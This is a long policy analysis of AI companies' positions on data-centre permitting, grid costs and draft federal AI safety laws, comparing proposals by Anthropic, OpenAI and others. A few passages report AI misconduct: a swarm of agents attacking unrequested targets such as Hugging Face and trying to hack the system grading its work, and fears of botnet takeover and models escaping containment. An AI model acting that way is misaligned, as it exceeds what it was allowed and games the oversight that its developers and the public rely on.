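In *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, the company proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027. In its July report, it estimated the need at 50 gigawatts or more by 2028 and listed steps the president could take without new powers from Congress. The government could lease military and Energy Department land to data centre builders, which would spare them state and local zoning. It could carry out one environmental review for data centres as a class, and use existing federal powers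 over transmission to avoid lengthy state reviews. It could require that projects critical to national security be connected to the grid. Anthropic also wanted exemptions from detailed review for some geothermal, gas and nuclear projects.

Google's 2025 filing focused on the risk that the grid would not meet future demand, while OpenAI presented infrastructure investment as a way to outpace China, according to American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, asked for shorter environmental reviews and early feedback on the accuracy of applications. Microsoft and Amazon devoted much of their 2025 requests to electricity and permits. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, represents Meta on these issues, as well as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The American Energy + AI Coalition (2025), a group of electricity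 and technology interests, backed a House bill to simplify NEPA reviews and wanted an end to "frivolous, activist-driven litigation".

Anthropic was the only one of the three leading developers to propose a legal duty to test in 2025, yet it also published a detailed plan for building faster. In March it did not ask the White House to override state AI laws, but in July it proposed ways around state and local control of land and power lines. The other companies may well have welcomed the same measures.

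### What Washington granted

Faster building had support in both parties. In January 2025 the Biden White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) recommended quicker grid connections and lighter review of some transmission projects. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order covering, among others, data centre projects that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand. He told agencies to exempt qualifying projects from detailed NEPA review where they could, change pollution rules to speed up permits, and offer federal land. Anthropic applauded the administration's commitment to faster permits. The order matched several proposals in Anthropic's *Build AI in America*, but that report had come out only two days earlier, so it can hardly have inspired the order.

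The federal Permitting Council then began treating a power plant, its transmission line and the data centre as one project instead of three. The council's director, Emily Domenech, said this cut the time per project by 25%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* (2026).

Congress made larger changes in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA. The Senate passed it 62 to 33, according to Common Dreams' *Will House Democrats Fight BAAJA*, and Trump signed it on 3 December 2026. National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* explains the main provisions. Agencies taking part in a NEPA review generally have 90 days after it ends to decide on any remaining permits. Opponents have 150 days to bring most challenges. If a court finds a NEPA violation, the approval ordinarily stays in effect while the agency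 corrects it.

NetChoice welcomed the law's "clear timelines and real accountability", according to Neenan's *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026). Environmental groups objected most to the limits on courts. NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* cites a judge who stopped a data centre on public land in Nevada after the administration tried to fast-track it. Under the new law, a judge could not do that on NEPA grounds, even if officials had skipped the review entirely. The law also lets builders fill up to two acres of streams and wetlands without an individual permit. That is four times the previous limit and in line with the Data Center Coalition's recommendation.

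### Who pays for the grid

Utilities usually spread the cost of new transmission lines across all their customers, so a data centre can raise the bills of households that get nothing from it. California's grid operator projected that data centres could require up to $1.8 billion of upgrades in the utility PG&E's territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers reach deal in high-stakes fight over regulating data centers* (2026). In an October 2025 letter to the Data Center Coalition, members of Congress complained that families and small businesses were increasingly paying for the industry's growth (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025).

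Hardly anyone now openly defends making other customers pay for the grid costs of large new electricity users. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that wants power plants and lines built quickly, argues in *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* that these users should cover their own costs. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay the full cost of grid upgrades for its data centres through higher monthly charges, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs* (2026).

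The companies differed more over whether to put the principle into law. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a House bill, would make states consider a standard under which large electricity users pay the full cost of the new generation and transmission they need. Portuondo (2026), in *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*, reports that Microsoft fully endorsed the bill and Google called it a positive step. Amazon supported "the idea", the Data Center Coalition was still reviewing the details, and Meta, Oracle and xAI did not reply to the reporter. Supporting the bill did not necessarily mean supporting mandatory testing, since Google backed the bill but had asked for testing to stay voluntary.

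Endorsing the bill also committed companies to little, because states could consider the standard and then reject it. California's SB 886, by contrast, would have made data centres pay up front for the wider grid upgrades they required. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group that represents Google and Microsoft, opposed it and a companion bill for "singling out" one kind of power user. The two companies were therefore supporting the principle at the federal level while their trade group opposed a binding version in California. The Legislature passed SB 886 on 31 August in a compromise form that directs regulators to set a special rate for data centres, as KTVU's *California lawmakers pass slew of data center bills* reports.

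Under BAAJA's binding federal rules for data centres that connect after the signing, utilities may not shift the costs the law covers to other retail customers, and states may charge data centres more than other large users. NRDC accepts that these rules protect households from paying for federally regulated grid upgrades, but notes that growing demand can still raise wholesale electricity prices and gas bills. Oil Change International, a campaign group, cited projections by the research firm Rhodium that electricity prices would rise about 8% by 2040 even with the law. The same projections show a 13% rise without it, according to Common Dreams' *Analysis Shows Permitting Bill Won’t Stop 'Skyrocketing' US Energy Prices*, so they are a poor argument for rejecting it.

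A company can avoid many grid charges by generating its own power. Hyman and Tilles, in *Will the Senate's BAAJA Bill Let AI Giants Outmuscle Utilities?*, write that in November 2026 Anthropic announced a multi-billion-dollar purchase, mostly of gas turbines, for a Texas site. Neighbours of such a plant may avoid paying for a new power line but have to live with the plant's pollution.

### Water, local consent and the response of the states

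In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed data centre construction in their communities. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution. In June, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, became the first American city to ban data centres by popular vote. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local data centre measures and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Many were narrower than a ban, such as a 25-megawatt cap on power demand or a 180-day pause.

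State governments began to act too. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium on data centres because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. Associated Press' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped permits for large new data centres in July for up to a year. This had a limited effect on the industry because the largest data centres were being built elsewhere. A decision in Texas in August mattered much more. The state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had courted the industry, barred new data centres from the grid until regulators had reviewed their use of power and water. Trump called this a mistake.

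Within days, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon had all expressed support for Abbott's standards or promised to meet them. OpenAI pledged to pay for its own infrastructure and minimise water use, and Meta announced a fund for water and energy projects, educators and first responders, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation* (2026). Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, took the companies' enthusiasm as a sign that the rules suited them. The promises on water were vaguer than those on electricity, because a regulator can check who paid for a substation, but a pledge to "minimise" water use sets no limit.

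Better disclosure would help with the problem of data centres' water use. Newsom vetoed a California water-disclosure bill in 2025, saying he was reluctant to impose "rigid" reporting requirements, and legislators passed new disclosure bills in 2026. Local opposition is harder for a company to address, because some residents do not want a data centre on any terms. Building on federal land takes the zoning decision away from those residents. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that some of its options would have political drawbacks.

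Anthropic spent nearly $90,000 on all its lobbying of the California Legislature in the first half of 2026, according to KPBS's *The data center backlash is here* (2026), an article by the news site CalMatters based on lobbying filings. State law does not require companies to divide spending by bill, and the evidence does not support Mother Jones's report that Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in the past year pushing policies that favour data centres. Anthropic did pay a lobbyist to influence decisions on data centres, but a spokesperson said the company neither supported nor opposed any specific California bill and was also interested in AI safety. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft left the subject to their trade groups.

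### Whether faster building leaves less time for safeguards

The pace of data centre construction affects when more powerful models arrive. The usual case for combining fast building with strict testing is that the two sets of rules govern different things, which is true but leaves out this effect. Anthropic wrote that models' capabilities grow predictably with the computing power and energy used to train them. It expected to use a 2-gigawatt data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. If permits delayed those sites by two years, runs of that size would probably come later, and evaluators and safety researchers would have longer to prepare. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would use construction in roughly this way, halting new AI data centres until safeguards address AI risks, energy use and effects on the public, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

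Anthropic argues that without enough power at home, American developers may move operations overseas, where foreign adversaries could get at sensitive technology. It also noted that China had added over 400 gigawatts to its grid in a year, while the United States had added several dozen. If so, slow American permits might do little to delay AI development. But Anthropic has an interest in faster permits, and moving abroad also takes time.

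A construction freeze is also a crude safety measure. Many forecasters expect running models for customers to need at least as much power as training them, so a freeze would hold back ordinary use too. Developers could still improve their models with existing data centres, and they would not have to spend the extra time on safeguards.

Binding tests would let an authority keep a powerful model that arrives early from the public until its safeguards are ready, whereas voluntary testing leaves that decision to the developer. The model might still be dangerous inside the company even if its release is blocked. A company that wants to build quickly and takes the risks seriously therefore has more reason to accept binding tests.

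Anthropic's two positions became harder to reconcile in September 2026, when Amodei called on leading firms to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the ideas in Amodei's essay about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. Anthropic had said in its 2025 report that 20 to 25 of the 50 gigawatts it wanted were for training frontier models, though a developer that slowed its training could still want more power to serve customers.

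## The rules that companies and investors have drafted themselves

Cimino made that remark in October 2026 while defending a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. The bill was the latest of four texts in which AI companies and their investors set out the federal rules they want. A company that writes its own rules chooses the wording, so the texts show which duties it can accept. They are also more specific than the 2025 filings, so a reader can work out what each would let the government do about a particular company with a dangerous model.

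Andreessen Horowitz published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* in December 2025. OpenAI published a nine-page blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. On 10 June, Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*, along with an essay by Dario Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress, and the company confirmed it the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. The bill differs from the framework more than that statement suggests.

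| | Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Base models, except "less powerful" ones | The "most capable" models; no figures | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Frontier developers; press and legal summaries give no figures |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack; cyberattack; evading human control | The same, plus misalignment and self-improvement | Biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, automated research | The same four |
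| Who tests | A federal office, as one option | CAISI, plus private assessors that it certifies | The developer, plus an independent evaluator | The developer, plus evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| After a bad result | No provision | CAISI recommends fixes; the developer decides | Options include fines, bans on new models and limits on existing ones | A judge can suspend the model if the risk is imminent |
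| State laws | Congress leads on development; states police use | Federal law overrides state laws on the same risks | Override only for an equally strong federal law, and narrowly | Federal law overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incidents |
| Liability | State tort claims continue | No blanket protection | No protection for complying | State common law continues |

Google, Microsoft and xAI have also made proposals, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes as less detailed, and with fewer explicit limits, than one Amodei made in November. It does not list Meta or Nvidia. In July 2026, the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot released one that rivalled the best American systems. OpenAI joined that campaign. Amodei did not sign,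 but he denied wanting a ban and asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models before release, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. The letter is good evidence that its signatories oppose restrictions on open models, but not of what testing they would accept.

### Which companies and which dangers

Anthropic gave the most precise definition of the companies it wanted to regulate. Its proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP in most American bills, so it covers more models, but the revenue and spending thresholds exclude smaller companies. A government agency would review the criteria every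 year. Anthropic expected that developers might eventually need less compute to train a dangerous model, and suggested that lawmakers might then want a threshold based on what a model can do.

OpenAI wanted a "narrowly targeted" requirement but did not propose a compute threshold. It called California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 the foundation for a federal law. If Congress built on them, it might well start from the usual threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. Andreessen Horowitz would exempt less powerful models from its disclosure rule, but it did not propose a threshold either.

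OpenAI's list of dangers is the longest. It includes *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic limited its testing duties to biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It left out chemical and nuclear weapons. A model would therefore not trigger those duties solely because it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the kind of knowledge that Scale AI's chemistry test measures.

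Andreessen Horowitz wanted a better understanding of the same dangers but argued that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" of cyberattacks because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. In the same passage, the firm wrote that AI lets people with minimal technical skill carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Its argument is weak because equal help to both sides still increases the danger if the attacker needs only an afternoon and the defender is a rural water utility with nobody to install the patch.

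### Who does the testing

OpenAI changed its position more than any other company between the 2025 filings and these drafts. It had wanted testing to be voluntary, but in June 2026 it asked Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. The evaluation would cover each model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk.

The duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, so OpenAI asked Congress to make the office permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it classified computing. Congress would also set CAISI a deadline for each evaluation. If the office missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Because CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, that exception could easily become the normal case. A company could bring this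 about without obstructing the evaluators, by releasing models faster than they could test them.

OpenAI also proposed two kinds of private checks. Large developers would pay for a yearly compliance audit. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically carry out independent assessments, starting with progress towards AI self-improvement, the security of models and the use of powerful models inside the company. A pre-release test would miss the dangers of internal use, because a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

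Anthropic's framework relied on private evaluators from the start. A developer would test its own models and publish a report on their risks at least every six months. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would then read the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The evaluator would generally be free to publish whatever it wanted, except confidential information. This is an independent assessment, as defined earlier, and goes well beyond a compliance audit.

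But the framework does not clearly require the evaluator to finish before a release. The developer must publish test results when it releases a markedly more capable model, while the outside review comes after the risk reports. Amodei personally asked for more. In June he wanted mandatory tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, going beyond Trump's voluntary order, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July he specified that the tests should come before release.

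Private evaluators also depend for business on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic acknowledged in the framework that developers might look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators, assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and pay them from a common fund. The bill allowed developers to pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

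Andreessen Horowitz made the most limited suggestion. It described, as "one option", a federal office that would test for national security capabilities, develop benchmarks and gather evidence for policymakers. Developers would not have to submit their models to it.

### State laws and liability

The investment firm kept the division it had proposed in 2025, in which Congress would govern how companies develop models and states would police how people use them. State testing laws regulate development, so such a federal law would presumably displace them. Instead, developers of the more powerful models would publish "model facts", which the firm compares to a nutrition label. These would cover who built the model and when, its purpose, the languages it handles and its terms of service, but not its dangers. The firm also wanted Congress to preserve state tort claims, the lawsuits that injured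 people bring for compensation. In negligence cases, judges would take account of a company's good-faith safeguards and its size.

Under the approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism", the states develop a common set of rules, Congress adopts them nationwide, and the federal version then overrides state laws on the same risks. In 2025 OpenAI wanted relief from state laws only for companies that joined its voluntary programme. The 2026 version would give every developer that relief, but in return for binding duties. OpenAI also dropped its request for protection from liability and opposed "blanket safe harbors", a phrase that does not rule out narrower ones.

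Anthropic's framework is the most protective of state law. Anthropic argued that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Even then, federal law should override state law only on specific functions such as testing, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. A company that complied would gain neither immunity from lawsuits nor a presumption in its favour.

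The October bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical-incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Such rules make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The dispute over the bill came to be mainly about whether it offered enough in exchange to meet Anthropic's own condition.

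The three published texts also propose some deregulation. Competitors that share information about attacks or safety problems risk breaking competition law, so all three firms wanted legal protection for such sharing. Andreessen Horowitz also wanted to loosen the rules on how banks validate their models, which it said were holding back AI defences against fraud and hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic proposed duties for developers, along with many measures for governments to fund or require of others. Anthropic's measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling reusable respirators and patching critical infrastructure faster. These would help against dangerous models from any country, including models whose developers ignore American law.

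### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year from AI and has trained a model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An outside evaluator concludes that the model poses a significant risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, even with its safeguards on.

Under Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap, the finding would have no legal effect. The developer would have no duty to hire the evaluator or publish the result. If the model was powerful enough for the disclosure requirement to apply, the developer would publish the "model facts" and could keep selling it. A federal testing office might discover the same danger, but the roadmap has no provision for what the office should do next. Legal consequences would come after an attack, when prosecutors could charge the attacker and the victims could sue.

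The rules in OpenAI's blueprint might not apply to this model. If Congress set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the model would be at 30% of it and exempt from the mandatory evaluation. If Congress set a lower threshold, CAISI would evaluate the model before release and recommend fixes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and explain why the remaining risk was "appropriately managed". It could then release the model, since CAISI would have no authority to approve or block the release. OpenAI did want enforceable penalties for companies that neglect their safety obligations, and a prosecutor might argue that releasing this model counted as neglect. But the blueprint does not make clear who would decide that a developer's explanation was inadequate.

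The developer clearly falls under Anthropic's framework because it exceeds both the compute and the revenue thresholds. The evaluator's finding also matches a violation Anthropic listed, namely that a model "as deployed" poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite active safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem and, in an extreme case, restrict access to this model. Restricting access would achieve little if the developer had published the model's weights.

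Anthropic, however, presented those powers as "possible approaches" for policymakers to choose from and combine, separately from the enforcement provisions it recommended. Those provisions penalize false statements, failures to test or report, and retaliation against whistleblowers. A legislature could adopt all of them and still have no way to act against this developer, which had hired its evaluator and told the truth. Anthropic did write that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, and that governments could begin with a lighter approach.

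Under the draft bill, an evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department can then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The risk must be imminent, and the possible harm must reach the usual threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The evaluator in this case found a *significant* risk. A model that could help a competent terrorist at some unknown point in the next few years is a significant danger, but it is hard to call the danger imminent when nobody knows of any such terrorist. If the judge agreed that the danger was not imminent, the model would stay on sale, although the same finding counted as a violation in Anthropic's June framework.

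If the risk counted as imminent, the department would also have to explain why no less restrictive measure would work, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). The bill preserves the government's powers under other laws. There is also some doubt about whether the bill covers this developer. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), lists the revenue and spending thresholds as part of the June framework and does not attribute them to the bill.

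### Whether OpenAI's blueprint could work

The most detailed criticism of the blueprint concerns whether anyone could carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed it provision by provision and found that its most important requirements depend on agreed methods, which do not yet exist, for measuring self-improvement, loss of control, or even how much a model helps with cyber or biological attacks. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop these methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, though several duties depend on the term. The institute compared this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, under which officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident four years later.

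The institute is more worried about the order of events. Congress can override state laws in a day, but an evaluation office and a profession of certified assessors take years to build. If preemption came first, the state laws would be gone before the federal system could replace them. OpenAI had partly anticipated this. It wanted CAISI to take on new duties gradually, and preemption only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". That phrase could mean that the framework is working, or merely that Congress has passed it. OpenAI did not include a sentence tying preemption to CAISI's first completed evaluations, which would have settled the matter.

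The institute pointed out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry. This applies at least as much to Anthropic's framework, although Anthropic acknowledged that a government evaluator might eventually replace the private ones.

### The quarrel over Anthropic's bill

Almost nobody outside Anthropic defended the bill without reservations. Its mildest prominent critic was Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who called it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had. He still judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, which gives the Commerce Department strong powers to write detailed rules and issue emergency orders. But he found some improvements, including that evaluators would work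 with a developer continuously and have better access to information.

His sharpest objection was that evaluators would register with the government but would not need a licence. He expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering developers the cheapest, least bothersome audit. Even if Anthropic chose a demanding evaluator, its competitors could choose a lenient one. Four months earlier, Anthropic had suggested exploring a licensing system.

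Zvi Mowshowitz, who published his own comments along with Bullock's and others', thought Anthropic's bill might be no better than passing nothing. It seemed to him like something opponents of regulation would write. He objected that the states would lose their most important AI safety laws and the public would get some transparency and little enforcement in return. He also objected to the timing, because Republicans would control Congress until January and he had been warning that the industry would use those last weeks to push preemption through.

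Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, argued that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law. One provision appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court decisions that suspend the development or use of a model. Only the federal government could then suspend one, and it would have to meet a very high standard. Calvin noted that the court would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Exame reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that developers would write their own safety standards and could relax them.

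Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, criticized Anthropic by its own standard. In June the company had written that Congress should override state laws only for a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. The bill was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws, so by that standard it should not have preempted any state laws. This is the most damaging of the criticisms because it doesn't depend on how dangerous one thinks AI is. The worked case supports it, because a finding that would have counted as a violation in June might have no consequence in October.

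Cimino replied on 18 October, two days after the leak. He wrote that the bill was a translation of the June ideas that congressional offices had asked for, and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. On preemption, he argued that some members of Congress will not support a safety law unless it also limits regulation, so a bill that leaves every state law in place may never pass. He promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

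He defended the role of the court by comparing it with workplace and chemical safety, where officials can ask a judge for a quick order. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that officials can never use it. He added that Anthropic had taken the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds from California law, and that it had updated its ideas since June. A judge could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and developers would have to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems.

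Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use as a big improvement but rejected the comparison with workplace safety, because an unsafe factory does limited harm while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He noted that even in a workplace emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing the employer. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

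He also thought that recent events had discredited the thresholds. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the system that was grading their work, as Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) recounts. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incident fell far short of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Yet it was the clearest warning so far of what an uncontrolled model might do. A threshold based on harm will always miss this kind of warning, which is valuable because it comes before the harm.

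Bullock made a serious case for the limits on government power, even though he preferred the FRONTIER Act. Emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to turn against a company he dislikes. The Pentagon had already banned Anthropic in February 2026, and in June the administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch that could make it stop at any moment.

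The fear of a hostile president justifies some of the bill but not all of it. Court review protects a company from a vindictive president even if the government only has to prove that a risk is inadequately controlled, rather than that a catastrophe is imminent. A rule that equally capable models must get equal treatment, which Anthropic had proposed in June, also protects companies. In the same document, Anthropic had suggested letting the agency act immediately in an emergency, with the order expiring after a set time unless a court upheld it. This would have met much of Mowshowitz's objection while keeping the protection of a court. Fear of the president is an even weaker reason to take away states' power to halt a model, since governors do not answer to the White House.

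Amodei answered Calvin in a long post that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By Mowshowitz's summary, he accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better but argued that the decisions it had made against its own interests outweighed its mistakes. He cited his June call for a power to block releases, for which critics attacked the company intensely, and Anthropic's months-long delay in making Mythos generally available. These examples are fair evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they do not explain why the bill was weaker than the framework.

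On 30 November Amodei changed the company's position again. His new outline for legislation would have federal law set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This approach, called floor preemption, drops the part of the October bill that had angered critics most. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules. Anthropic had taken three positions on state law within six months, and only the one in the leaked bill would have replaced most existing state rules.

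### Proposals to slow down

All four texts mainly concern how developers test and release their models. In September 2026 Amodei made a more ambitious proposal to control how fast the models improve.

His first reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that the companies did not fully control their agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much from current models, he argued, so an extra year or two would be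 worth having.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because companies are unlikely to follow limits if they cannot tell whether their competitors are following them too.

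Altman backed the plan and promised that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed it, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be a much smaller concession, since Amodei worried most about the models that companies use internally to build the next models. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Trump rejected the idea, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

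Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but did not want the industry to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has an interest in a rule that slows everyone equally, because the company would stay ahead. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the pace, but it does not show that the present pace is safe.

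Amodei's November outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers part of this by turning the plan into proposed law. It has five elements:

- Developers would assess risks before they train a powerful model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests.
- Every frontier developer would have embedded evaluators.
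- A developer would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
- The government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The licences would meet Bullock's objection to the October bill. That bill already let a judge suspend a model's development, but only if the risk was imminent. Under the last element of the outline, the finding of significant risk in the worked case could be enough to block the model without proof that the risk was imminent, though much would depend on where Congress set the limits.

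Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily. InfoCom reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security work. It also plans to try a 14-day waiting period before a new model helps with research on its successors, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei suggested for the law. The period may be shorter because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors. Some members of Congress consider even the full proposal too weak. Representative Greg Casar replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. He has a bill with Senator Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

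Even if Congress adopted Amodei's outline, officials would have to judge when safeguards had improved enough for a developer to go further. The Institute for Security and Technology's complaint about missing methods applies even more to that judgement than to OpenAI's blueprint. Evaluators can count how many hacking tasks a model completes, but they have no comparable way to measure how much control over the model would be enough.

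## Positions on state safety bills, 2023 to 2026

A bill that may soon pass is a harder test of a company than a text it drafted itself, because other people chose the bill's duties, penalties and deadlines. A company that opposes the bill usually gives reasons, which anyone can check against the bill's wording.

The companies' 2023 statements, made before any of these bills existed, are the baseline for judging their later positions. That May, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. CSIS also describes OpenAI as openly advocating licensing that year. Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models later in May. Licensing combines a compulsory test with the power to block a release, so both companies had asked for more than any state later enacted.

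### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. An early version required developers to determine that a model was safe before they started training it, according to a March letter from CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce. The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train, along with some models built from them. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists the main duties. A developer had to:

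- adopt a safety and security protocol before training
- be able to shut the model down completely
- assess the model's risks
- submit to third-party audits
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. The state's attorney general could have gone to court before any harm happened.

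OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that frontier models raise national security questions, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that companies might leave California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, because Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, but objected to California being in charge and hardly at all to what developers would have to do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, says OpenAI objected to third-party evaluations and incident reporting, but Kwon's letter mentions neither.

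A preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's position in 2023, when he wanted a federal agency. But the federal bills that Kwon offered as alternatives were much weaker. OpenAI had endorsed three of them. One would have given the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, one would have given researchers access to computing power, and one concerned AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have required developers to get a license or test their models.

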